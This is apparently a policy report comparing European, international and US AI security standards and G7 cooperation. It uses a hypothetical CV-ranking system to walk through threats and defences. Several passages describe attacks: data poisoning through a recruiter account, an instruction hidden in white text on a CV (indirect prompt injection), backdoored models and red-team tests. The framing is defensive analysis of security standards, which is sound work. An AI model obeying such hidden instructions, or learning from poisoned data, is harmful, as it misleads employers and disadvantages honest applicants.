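The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group deals more directly with standards. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting*, the group dates from 2024 and brings together the heads of national cybersecurity agencies, and its aims include dialogue on standards. France, Germany and Italy are full members. The Commission and ENISA attend as "guest participants", according to *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026) by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which leads the group this year.

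In its declaration of 27 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) made AI one of four priorities and mentioned model poisoning and data theft as risks. It said international standards "could help countries" take a common approach to securing models, and that countries could look to existing standards or those in development. This wording does not commit countries to anything, and the declaration does not name a standard. The UK could promote ETSI's EN 304 223 and France could promote prEN 18282, and both would be following the declaration.

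In a more concrete guide published the same month, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposes minimum contents for a software bill of materials for AI. This inventory covers models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties as well as code libraries, so it addresses part of the lineage problem that Bezombes and colleagues described.

For each model, the inventory should include a hash value, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the model file. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a free image model, a factory could compare fingerprints to see whether its weld-inspection system contained that exact file. The fingerprint would also change if someone tampered with the file later. It would not reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. If the supplier had retrained the model before selling it, the fingerprints would not match, and the factory would need the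 model's lineage entry, which should name the earlier model.

The guide is voluntary and explicitly creates no standards. Whoever compiles an inventory should sign it digitally, using a method that a relevant authority has approved. The guide lists approvals by NIST, ISO/IEC and ENISA as examples, which links ENISA's work to NIST's in a small way. A firm that already uses a method approved by one of these bodies does not have to switch.

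G7 digital ministers discussed the security of the most advanced models on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the statement that the French chair issued afterwards. The statement names the European standards bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, along with the international ISO-IEC, among the organisations whose work G7 members could use. The ministers also considered setting up a high-level group to connect the G7's separate groups on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to do so.

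The US will take over the cybersecurity group for 2027. The European Commission (2026) said in June that it would draw on EU laws to advance its priorities at the group's autumn meeting, before the handover.

### Who signed the 2023 guidelines?

In November 2023, weeks after the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British and US cybersecurity agencies published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work with its US counterpart, CISA. Industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries contributed, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The guidelines advise developers on design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They closely follow NIST's secure software development framework, according to Industrial Cyber's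 *CISA, NCSC roll out guidelines for secure AI system development*.

CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations that "co-sealed", or put their names to, the guidelines. They came from 18 countries, six of them in the EU. The table compares the European names on the guidelines with those on this year's G7 guide to AI inventories.

| Country or EU body | 2023 guidelines | 2026 G7 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | NÚKIB | Not a G7 member |
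| Estonia | RIA and NCSC-EE | Not a G7 member |
| France | ANSSI | ANSSI |
| Germany | BSI | BSI |
| Italy | ACN | ACN |
| Poland | NASK | Not a G7 member |
| European Commission | Did not sign | Collaborated |
| ENISA | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Six of the EU's 27 member states endorsed the guidelines in 2023, but ENISA did not, and nobody signed for the EU as a whole. ENISA's absence does not mean that it disagreed. The guidelines recommend building security in from the start and maintaining it throughout a system's life, much as ENISA's own framework had done earlier that year.

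National agencies have continued to act on their own. In July 2026, Czech, French, German and Italian agencies helped write US-led guidance on software inventories in general, according to New Zealand's NCSC. The UK and German governments have agreed to work together on research, testing and the development of international standards for advanced AI, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*.

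This lets an agency with relevant expertise contribute without waiting for 27 governments to agree, and the guidelines might have been blander if they had needed that agreement. But a partner who wants to know Europe's position gets several national signatures instead, mostly from larger countries. A provider in Germany also gains little legal certainty from the guidelines, because the BSI's support for them does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

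### One international standard or a European one?

The EU wants standards that work across borders and also reflect its own law. Cross-border standards matter most to firms that export. A Canadian company that sells a CV sorter in Canada, Japan and the EU would like to test it once against attacks that hide invisible text in CVs, then use the results in all three markets. Common standards also make technical sense, because the attack works the same way in every country.

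But a harmonised standard has to support EU law, and an international standard may not do that well enough, as is the case with ISO/IEC 42001. Countries without a similar law have little reason to spend years rewriting an international standard to fit the AI Act.

*An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, sets out how the EU plans to use its own standards system to gain influence over international standards. It hopes to strengthen its industry, its technological sovereignty and the protection of its values this way, "while pursuing international cooperation in standard setting". Promoting its own interests fits well with cooperation if other countries adopt European texts, which the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements between the standards bodies make easier. The strategy is less clear about what should happen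 if those countries prefer their own texts.

Companies outside Europe have reason to object that they must meet European requirements to sell there, while only the national members of CEN and CENELEC vote on the standards. The UK still has a vote on prEN 18282 despite leaving the EU, but Japan and Canada could only send observers to the committee's meeting in Copenhagen. The problem is worse for small firms, because large foreign technology companies can take part through their European offices. TECH7 (2026), a group of technology trade associations from the G7 countries and the EU, puts it more mildly, asking governments to "deepen coordination on digital policy".

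Under mutual recognition, the EU and a partner would each keep their own rules but accept checks carried out under the other's. This could reduce duplicate work without requiring identical standards. The Commission wants to explore such agreements for the Cyber Resilience Act. Extending them to the AI Act would be harder, because the partner would need requirements comparable to Article 15, and the EU has not yet settled how to measure compliance with that article.

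A more modest division of labour seems achievable sooner. International standards could define the attacks and describe how to test for them, while European standards could set out how much risk is acceptable under EU law. A Canadian company would then run one set of tests for both the EU and Japan, even if the EU required a better result. Europeans would first have to agree among themselves, starting with what counts as data poisoning.

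### Has cooperation changed any standard?

There is no clear public evidence that ENISA's working arrangements, the cyber dialogues or the G7 group have changed the wording of an AI security standard. Such influence would be hard to detect because experts can pick up ideas from many sources.

The G7 group's guide to AI inventories is unlikely to have influenced the draft of prEN 18282 that went to public enquiry. The group finished the guide in February 2026 and published it in May, the month the enquiry opened. CEN-CENELEC's experts had already rewritten the draft by then. Commenters could have proposed parts of the guide during the enquiry, and the next version of the standard could still draw on it.

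ETSI's EN 304 223 is a more promising case because it grew out of a British government code of practice. British officials may have carried ideas from the 2023 guidelines into the code, and from there into the standard. But they would have done so by bringing a text to a standards body, and they didn't need the dialogues for that.

The EU may soon try to change the international standards on disclosing vulnerabilities. The European Commission's July Action Plan calls for a review of whether these ISO/IEC standards are still suitable now that AI finds flaws quickly, and describes international cooperation on this as essential. The EU has no vote at ISO, whose members are national standards bodies. If the review finds that the standards need changing, the Commission will have to persuade those bodies, including some outside Europe.

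## What would the draft European standard make providers do?

A provider that wants to sell a high-risk AI system in Europe will probably turn first to prEN 18282, whatever the EU agrees with its partners abroad. Under the version that CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, the provider would describe the system and the conditions it runs in, look for weaknesses and for threats that could exploit them, decide which risks matter, choose measures, test them and document the work.

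The steps are easier to follow with an example. This one is an illustration, and its details do not come from the draft. A provider sells a system that ranks job applicants. A language model scores each CV, recruiters see the applicants in order of score, and every month the provider retrains the model on the recruiters' choices. Two parties try to cheat:

- A recruitment agency, which some employers have given an account, keeps choosing its own candidates whether or not they are suitable. This poisons the feedback that the model learns from.
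- An applicant hides an instruction to the model in white text on a CV.

### Describing the system

The provider starts with the "circumstances", which CEN-CENELEC defines as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. The "environment" covers long-term factors, such as the organisation and its computers. In the example, the web page where applicants upload CVs is part of the environment. A week in which 2,000 people apply for one job is a circumstance that matters because recruiters may then read only the top 20 CVs.

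The provider also lists the assets that need protection. An annex on AI-specific assets is normative, which means that it forms part of the requirements. CEN-CENELEC's definitions suggest that these assets can include training data, the model, and its "configuration", meaning the settings and hidden instructions that influence its behaviour. In this system, recruiters' clicks are among the most important assets because the model learns from them, but a security team used to protecting servers and databases might not think of them as an asset.

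### Weaknesses, threats and risks

The draft covers vulnerabilities before threats, which is sensible because a provider can examine its own system but has to guess who might attack it. The ranking system has at least two vulnerabilities. It learns from every choice a recruiter makes without checking that choice, and its file reader passes on text that no human can see. The matching threats are the agency and the applicant. The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a subclause that links them to each other and to the measures, so the provider should be able to trace each measure back to the problem it addresses.

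The draft's definition of cybersecurity, like recital 76 of the AI Act, covers only "malicious third parties", so feedback that reflects recruiters' honest preferences falls outside it, even if it skews the model. The agency is malicious, but it is debatable whether a company with its own account is a third party. The case of an employee who promotes a friend is even less clear.

The provider then has to decide which risks matter, and the draft defines risk in two ways. It defines "risk" as the AI Act does, by the probability and severity of harm. It defines "cybersecurity risk" by the probability and size of a loss or disruption, and a note to that definition mentions harm "to an organization". In the case of the ranking system, the two definitions could lead to different assessments. If the agency pushes three of its candidates onto each of 100 shortlists, 300 other applicants lose their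 places, but the provider may lose nothing, because the employers never find out. A provider that counted only its own losses would consider the risk minor. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the drafters probably don't want providers to assess risk this way.

### The link to risk management

A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026, prEN 18228), should prevent that mistake. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is not for managing risks to organisations. The provider of the ranking system would therefore have to consider risks to the 300 applicants.

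prEN 18282 does not set up a risk management system of its own. It helps the provider find AI-specific weaknesses, threats and risks, which the provider can then consider in its overall risk management. Under prEN 18228, the provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, estimates and evaluates each risk, reduces it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then judges all the remaining risks together. It also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including intentional misuse.

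A security measure can cause harm of its own, so it helps to deal with security risks alongside the others. For example, the provider could stop the cheat by rejecting every CV that contains invisible text. But this would also reject honest applicants whose CV template contains hidden labels for screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people. A team that looks at all the risks together is more likely to notice this discrimination than a security team, which might count the measure as a success.

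### Five threats and five kinds of measure

The measures take up about 12 pages, more than any other step. Article 15 lists five problems and five verbs for dealing with them, and CEN-CENELEC's draft has a subclause for each combination, 25 in all. A separate subclause covers generative models. The law firm Lewis Silkin had suggested looking to the US for help interpreting the verbs until the EU provided more guidance.

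CEN-CENELEC defines **detect** measures as those intended to identify attacks or attempted attacks. They can work during training, deployment or operation, for example by monitoring data or looking for unexpected behaviour.

**Control** measures limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "control", which in ISO/IEC 27002 covers security measures of every kind. It would therefore be a mistake for a firm to copy its existing list of controls into this part of the grid.

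The other three verbs are familiar from ordinary security work. To **prevent** an attack is to stop it from succeeding, to **respond** is to act once someone has noticed it, and to **resolve** it is to remove the cause and repair the damage.

The table shows how a provider might fill in the grid for the ranking system. The entries are illustrations, not the draft's requirements.

| Problem | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
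|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Learn only from verified recruiters | Look for accounts with unusual choices | Pause retraining | Delete the false choices and retrain | Limit each account's influence |
| Model poisoning | Vet the supplier of the language model | Test the model for hidden triggers | Take the model offline | Install a clean model | Compare scores with those of a second model |
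| Evasion | Remove invisible text | Compare the visible text with the text the model receives | Send suspicious CVs to a recruiter | Fix the file reader and rank the applicants again | Have a person read every shortlisted CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Show ranks instead of exact scores | Watch for mass queries | Suspend the account | Close the route that leaked the data | Limit queries per account |
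| Model flaws | Test before release | Monitor for strange rankings | Rank by hand for a while | Correct the model | Never let the system reject anyone by itself |

The grid's main advantage is that it makes gaps visible. A provider that has put all its effort into removing invisible text will see four other boxes in the same row, and may realise that it has no plan for when an attack succeeds.

The provider could guard against the agency by monitoring training data for statistical anomalies. *Development-time threats*, part of a free security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), suggests this. If most recruiters choose about 10% of the agency's candidates and the agency's own account chooses 90%, the provider should investigate. The agency may have an innocent explanation, such as knowing its candidates well.

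OWASP also recommends recording a fingerprint of the model's approved weights after training. If the provider later needs to restore an earlier model, it can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the stored copy.

Limiting each account's influence would help even if the provider never noticed the cheating. Suppose the model learns from 10,000 choices a month, 400 of them by the agency. A limit of 100 choices per account would cut the agency's share from 4% to about 1%, assuming no other account reaches the limit. The agency could get round the limit by opening more accounts, so the provider would also need to check who the recruiters are.

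The applicant's hidden instruction is harder to place in the grid. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and it is debatable whether an added sentence is small. The definition of model evasion fits better because it covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. The instruction also matches the draft's definition of an indirect prompt injection. If the instruction works and a recruiter chooses the applicant, the CV may enter next month's training data, where it could train the model to favour similar CVs.

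Removing invisible text before storing the CV deals with the problem whichever label applies, so the provider should not spend long finding the right one.

### Testing and documentation

The testing clause has separate parts for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms. It also covers composite tests and red-team tests, in which people play the attacker.

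The provider of the ranking system could test for poisoned feedback by training a copy of the model on data that includes invented choices by a fake agency, then comparing its rankings with the original's. It could test for hidden instructions by adding them in white text to a set of CVs and counting how many reach the shortlist. A composite test could use both CVs with hidden text and false choices that favour those CVs.

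Test results depend on how much the imagined attacker knows, which the draft addresses in a subclause. An applicant who guesses at a wording may fail, while a former employee who has seen the model's hidden instructions may succeed on the first try. If the provider tests only against attackers like the applicant, its system will look safer than it is.

The draft also covers which points in the life cycle trigger tests. A provider that retrains its system every month would need to automate most of its tests, or it would spend much of the year testing.

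In the last step, the provider documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and writes the security part of the instructions for use. Most of this is for whoever checks the system, but the instructions go to employers. If the provider relies on employers to have a person read every shortlisted CV, the provider has to say so in the instructions.

### When a provider can do something else

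CEN-CENELEC's introduction sets out four principles for applying the document:

1. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers can also use it for others.
2. It addresses AI-specific security risks. It complements conventional security and does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance or human oversight.
3. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternatives that it can justify in its technical documentation.
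4. Nobody can eliminate every risk, so the measures aim at appropriate resilience and do not guarantee protection against all attacks.

The third principle gives providers the most freedom. CEN-CENELEC explains that security techniques are still developing and are more mature for some types of system than others. For example, researchers may have a good way to find poisoned images but not poisoned hiring decisions. The provider of the ranking system could then limit each account's influence instead and explain why. Without this flexibility, the provider might have to buy a tool that does not work on its data, or give up on meeting the standard.

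But "reasonably attainable" could mean that no suitable technique exists, that a small firm lacks the staff to use one, or that the technique costs more than the provider wants to spend. The first is a good reason to use an alternative, but the last usually is not. The provider also writes its own justification, in a document that authorities can demand but rejected applicants will probably never see. If the justification is accepted as meeting the standard, and the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the provider gets the presumption of conformity even though it left out the technique.

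The principle's weight is also unclear. It appears in the introduction, which cannot contain requirements under the drafting rules for European standards. It also uses the verb "can", which a note elsewhere in the draft explains as expressing possibility, whereas standards normally use "may" to give permission. If a clause states that providers "shall" use a certain technique, a strict assessor could therefore reject an alternative. Moving the principle into the main text and defining "reasonably attainable" would help both providers and assessors.

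### The gap left by conventional security

The second principle excludes a great deal, because CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves the infrastructure that AI systems run on to existing standards and practices. BSI's original proposal for the standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, quotes an early draft of the European Commission's request, which asked for measures against attacks on training data, models and "the underlying ICT infrastructure", meaning ordinary computers and networks. (This BSI is the British standards body, not the German cybersecurity agency.)

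This avoids repeating what ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards already cover and lets the working group's experts concentrate on AI. But an attacker can easily combine conventional and AI-specific attacks. Suppose someone steals a recruiter's password and uses the account to submit false choices. The theft is a conventional attack, and the false choices are data poisoning. A provider that followed only prEN 18282 might notice the false choices, but the standard doesn't cover protecting the password.

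The draft does not make any conventional standard compulsory either. It has no normative references (other documents that a reader must also follow). Annex B recommends including AI in a firm's information security management, but the annex is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still conform.

A provider that installs its software on customers' computers may be able to fill the gap by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. Others will have to show in some other way that they have secured their infrastructure. How much they have to show will depend partly on Annex ZA of the final standard, which sets out how the standard relates to the AI Act's requirements.

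### How objective are the "objective criteria"?

According to its scope, the document "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. The same wording appears in the proposal that BSI published, which was written before the draft, so it originally described what the document was intended to provide.

The draft may not fully keep that promise. Its subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, although the tests range from poisoned data to stolen models. By comparison, the CEN/CENELEC draft on cyber resilience places "assessment criteria" beside individual requirements. prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If prEN 18282 does not specify them either, a provider that follows both documents will still have to choose its own.

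Whether the ranking system passes can depend on the limit the provider sets. Suppose the provider adds hidden instructions to 200 CVs and 12 of them reach the shortlist as a result. The attack's success rate is 6%, so the system passes if the limit is 10% and fails if it is 5%. The provider also chooses which applicants to count. If only 40 of the 200 were close enough to the shortlist for the trick to matter, and all 12 came from that group, the success rate among those 40 is 30%. Both percentages are correct, and a provider could report the lower one.

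"Objective" can still mean something useful here. The 2025 draft of the quality management standard, also from CEN-CENELEC, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification uses objective evidence to confirm that a product meets specified requirements. Validation also checks whether those requirements are adequate for the product's purpose. An assessor can verify that 12 of 200 CVs got through and that the provider's limit was 10%. Deciding whether 10% is good enough for a system that affects people's careers is part of validation and takes judgement.

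The flexibility is partly deliberate. The European Commission wants the standards to rest on risk assessment and reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, and one limit for every high-risk system would do neither. But the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards says they should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A provider that picks its limit after seeing its test results is making an arbitrary choice, even if it documents everything.

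The public enquiry was the obvious time to raise this, but little of the discussion is public. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, the British comment page, showed no comments in mid-July, and the Lithuanian page for the CEN-CENELEC draft showed none in early June, with five weeks left to comment. People could also email comments to BSI, so it may have received comments that the page doesn't show. Danish Standards and several partners held a webinar on how to comment, according to SFS Finnish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026).

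OWASP credits 17 volunteers with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026. Nine of them are in the US, including one who works for OpenAI. OWASP does not list their comments.

However, OWASP was not a neutral reviewer. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the organisation's board that its security framework had become part of an earlier draft, and argued that practitioners keep standards "practical and fair". Rob van der Veer founded the OWASP project that produced the framework and co-edits the standard, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The drafting team rewrote the text in late 2025, so it is unclear how much of OWASP's material remains. Practitioners like these are well placed to judge whether a measure works, but they are less likely to object that a rejected applicant cannot find out what limit the provider chose.

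The working group could make the criteria more objective without setting the same limit for every provider. It could require providers to choose their metrics and limits before testing, explain them in terms of harm to the people affected, and include the results in the instructions for use. An employer could then compare two ranking systems and ask why one provider tolerates twice as many successful attacks as the other.

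## What do ETSI, ISO/IEC and NIST ask for, and do they agree?

A provider that cannot wait for prEN 18282 can use other documents. ETSI and ISO/IEC have each published one on AI security in the past year, and NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks and is preparing two further guides. The documents cover much the same attacks but differ in whom they address and how much they require.

### ETSI's thirteen principles

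ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets baseline security requirements for all AI models and systems except those that academics build only for research. It groups 13 principles into five phases.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
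| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

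The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 include at least one requirement ("shall") and 23 are only recommendations ("should"). Every provision on the supply chain is a requirement, but four of the six on testing are recommendations, including the one to use independent security testers.

ETSI divides the work between three main roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, a System Operator deploys or maintains it, and a Data Custodian controls access to the data and protects its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. For the CV-ranking system, the provider would be the Developer and an employer that runs it would be a System Operator. The employer's HR department might be the Data Custodian for old applications. Article 15 of the AI Act puts its duties on the provider alone, whereas ETSI also requires the employer to log what the system and its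 users do.

ETSI also names two other groups, End-users (here, the recruiters) and Affected Entities. Rejected applicants should belong to the second group, but ETSI defines it as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. The wording is probably a drafting error, since a later provision recommends supporting Affected Entities after a security incident.

Some ETSI provisions are very broad. One requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", which combines the attacks and accidents that Article 15 separates. ETSI does not specify how well a system must withstand them, so an assessor would struggle to fail anyone on this provision alone.

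Other ETSI requirements are easier to check. Developers that let outside customers use a model through an API (an interface for other programs) must apply controls against attacks made through it. ETSI's example is a limit on how fast a customer can send queries, which slows down anyone trying to copy or poison the model.

Developers must also manage the risks of "superfluous functionalities". Suppose the CV ranker only needs to read text, but its language model also accepts images. An applicant could hide an instruction in a photograph. The provider could prevent this by switching off image input.

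When Developers cannot resolve a threat, they must report it to System Operators, who must inform End-users. This may be the most useful provision in EN 304 223. Under it, the firm with the car-damage classifier would at least have had to warn insurers about altered photographs.

### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 has British origins. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK, the standard builds on the joint guidelines that the UK and US led in 2023 and on the UK government's code of practice for AI cybersecurity. The government consulted internationally on the code in 2024.

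ETSI first published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" in it, as many as in the later standard. The approval procedure for the European standard ran from 8 September to 8 December, so the move from specification to standard took only eight months. The definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the code that a reader of the standard alone would not recognise.

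National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The UK government plans to update its code, which shaped the standard, to match it.

EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under any EU law. The Estonian standards body EVS (2025) lists "None" under directives and regulations in its catalogue entry. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act. A provider that followed all 72 of ETSI's provisions would gain no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the Act. The provider could use the results as evidence, but would have to explain why they are sufficient.

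The standard is still useful because it applies to systems outside the high-risk category, such as the car-damage classifier, and is free to download. Buyers, such as employers, can also cite it in contracts with suppliers. ETSI encourages this by recommending that organisations ensure their external providers follow the standard.

### ISO/IEC's guidance on threats

ISO/IEC 27090 is newer. The Serbian standards body's record, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (ISS, 2026), gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems, and aims to help them understand AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them.

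According to IsecT's commentary *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on the threat, its consequences and how to detect and mitigate an attack. One annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they target, and another covers federated learning.

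A full clause deals with how mitigations interact with threats and with each other, which is a problem in practice. For example, the provider of the CV ranker might store every query to detect attempts to copy the model, but it would then have to protect a large collection of personal data.

The document is guidance, so it sets no requirements that a firm could fail to meet. One advantage is that a committee can describe a defence that works only sometimes. Making that defence compulsory would force some firms to install something useless.

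IsecT criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Giving accidents little attention is consistent with the AI Act, which separates cybersecurity from robustness. The gap on insiders matters more, because an employee with access to the training data can poison it more easily than an outsider can. A firm would have to cover that risk through its general security measures.

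ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard has an annex with 38 controls specific to AI but leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001. A provider could use ISO/IEC 42001 to decide who is responsible for the CV ranker, ISO/IEC 27001 to secure its servers and data, and ISO/IEC 27090 to learn how someone might poison the model. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore be little evidence that the model resists attack.

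### NIST's taxonomy, profile and overlays

NIST has one finished document on the subject, the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2). The current edition dates from March 2025. AI 100-2 gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, so that other documents can refer to the attack precisely. It also describes defences and their limits, but does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

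The **Cyber AI Profile** is for people who manage an organisation's security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework groups security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile helps an organisation decide which outcomes to prioritise when it secures AI systems, uses AI for defence, or faces attackers who use AI. Only the part on securing AI systems overlaps with the European standards.

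The December 2025 version is a preliminary draft. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. The name changed because a US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old titles.

The **control overlays** are meant to be more practical. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular setting. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned an introduction and four volumes, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents.

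One of the two examples for predictive AI is a system that scans CVs, predicts candidates' success and learns from later interviews and hires. It closely resembles the CV ranker. The overlay assumes that the organisation already has the general controls for a moderate-impact system, much as prEN 18282 assumes conventional security.

NIST aimed to issue drafts of the introduction and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. But its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, still has the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

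### The documents side by side

The prices for prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27090 come from DIN, the German standards body, which sells the European draft. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) gives the price of the final draft of the international standard.

| Document | Scope | Binding force | Level | Attacks covered | Tests demanded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Any AI system meant for deployment | Voluntary requirements | Organisation and system | Adversarial attacks in general, with poisoning and privacy attacks named | Security tests before release and deployment | Free |
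| prEN 18282 (draft, May 2026) | High-risk systems; others by choice | None yet; presumption of conformity if finished and cited | System and model | The five problems in Article 15, plus threats to generative AI | Separate tests for poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality attacks, plus red-team tests | From €149.80 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (October 2026) | Organisations that develop or use AI | Guidance | System and model | At least a dozen | None compulsory | Final draft from €233.60 |
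| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management of AI in an organisation | Voluntary requirements | Organisation | None in technical detail | No attack tests | Paid |
| NIST AI 100-2 (March 2025) | Predictive and generative AI | Voluntary reference | Mainly model | The most detailed list | None compulsory | Free |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft, December 2025) | Securing AI, and AI in attack and defence | Voluntary guidance | Organisation | Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI | None compulsory | Free |
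| NIST control overlays (outline, January 2026) | Five planned use cases | Voluntary guidance | System | Attacks from AI 100-2 | Threat modelling; penetration tests proposed | Free |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the documents are written for different levels. ISO/IEC 42001 is for managers and NIST's taxonomy is mostly for engineers, so a provider can use both. EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 overlap far more, since both contain security requirements for a system.

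### One threat in every document

Suppose the provider of the CV ranker trains its model on job advertisements from the web and on recruiters' choices. The recruitment agency is still poisoning those choices by favouring its own candidates, and someone else has planted false advertisements on a public website.

The provider first needs to know **where the data came from**. ETSI requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it originated and how the model uses it, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's web address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher later reports that a website carried false advertisements from 3 to 9 May, the provider can then check whether it copied the site that week. Because ETSI doesn't require the address and date, a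 provider with vaguer records could conform and still be unable to check.

NIST's outline addresses origin through a proposed control on provenance. For data poisoning, it also recommends giving people and programs only the access they need. For example, the program that retrains the model could have its own identity, with access to only one dataset. This would make it harder for an intruder to tamper with the data, but would not stop the agency, which has a legitimate account.

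Next, ETSI requires the provider to **check and sanitise the data**, and to do so again whenever it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This clearly covers the recruiters' choices, but the standard does not specify which checks to use.

Vassilev and colleagues describe several defences against poisoned training data. In one early method, the developer tests how adding each record to the training data affects the model's accuracy, and excludes records that reduce it. The method needs reliable test data. If the provider measured accuracy against recent choices that included the agency's, the false records might appear to improve the model.

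A provider can also **train the model to limit the damage**. Vassilev and colleagues describe a defence that divides the data into separate subsets, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote to shortlist an applicant and 30 vote against. Each false record goes into only one subset, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker would need at least 20 false records to produce a tie.

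That guarantee would not help much, because an agency that submits 400 false choices could reach every subset. The provider could improve it by assigning each account, rather than each choice, to a subset. All the agency's choices would then affect a single model, and the agency would control one vote out of 100 unless it opened more accounts. However, each model would learn from about a hundredth of the data and would probably be less accurate.

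prEN 18282 goes furthest on **testing**, with a subclause on resistance to poisoning. ETSI requires a security assessment before release and recommends that threat modelling cover data poisoning, but does not require a poisoning test. This matters because a general accuracy test can easily miss an attack that favours only a few candidates. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cite a proof that defences face fundamental limits when the attacker targets a whole subgroup.

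**After release**, ETSI recommends that System Operators analyse their logs for signs of poisoning and make sure they can restore a known good state. Vassilev and colleagues add poison forensics, which traces an attack back to the training records that caused it. If the trace led to the agency's account, the provider could delete those choices and retrain the model. CEN-CENELEC covers this stage in its subclauses on responding to poisoning and resolving it.

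The other documents are less specific or serve a different purpose. ISO/IEC 27090 has a page of advice on recognising and mitigating poisoning. The Cyber AI Profile would help the provider decide how much priority to give the problem, and ISO/IEC 42001 would help it assign responsibility.

These instructions do not conflict. A provider could keep ETSI's records, apply one of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues describe, and run the European draft's test. But it could do much less and still meet EN 304 223.

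### Where the terms conflict

The documents use some of the same terms to mean different things, including **data poisoning**. CEN-CENELEC's definition covers retrieved data, whereas ETSI and Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to attacks on training. CEN-CENELEC adapted its definition from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and lists the changes it made. None of those changes concerns retrieved data, so the wider meaning seems to come from ISO/IEC.

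ETSI's definition does not cover a false refund policy planted among the files that a company chatbot searches. The planted policy is not a prompt injection either if the file contains no instructions. ETSI's general duty to withstand attacks should still cover it, but the provision on recording the source of public training data would not.

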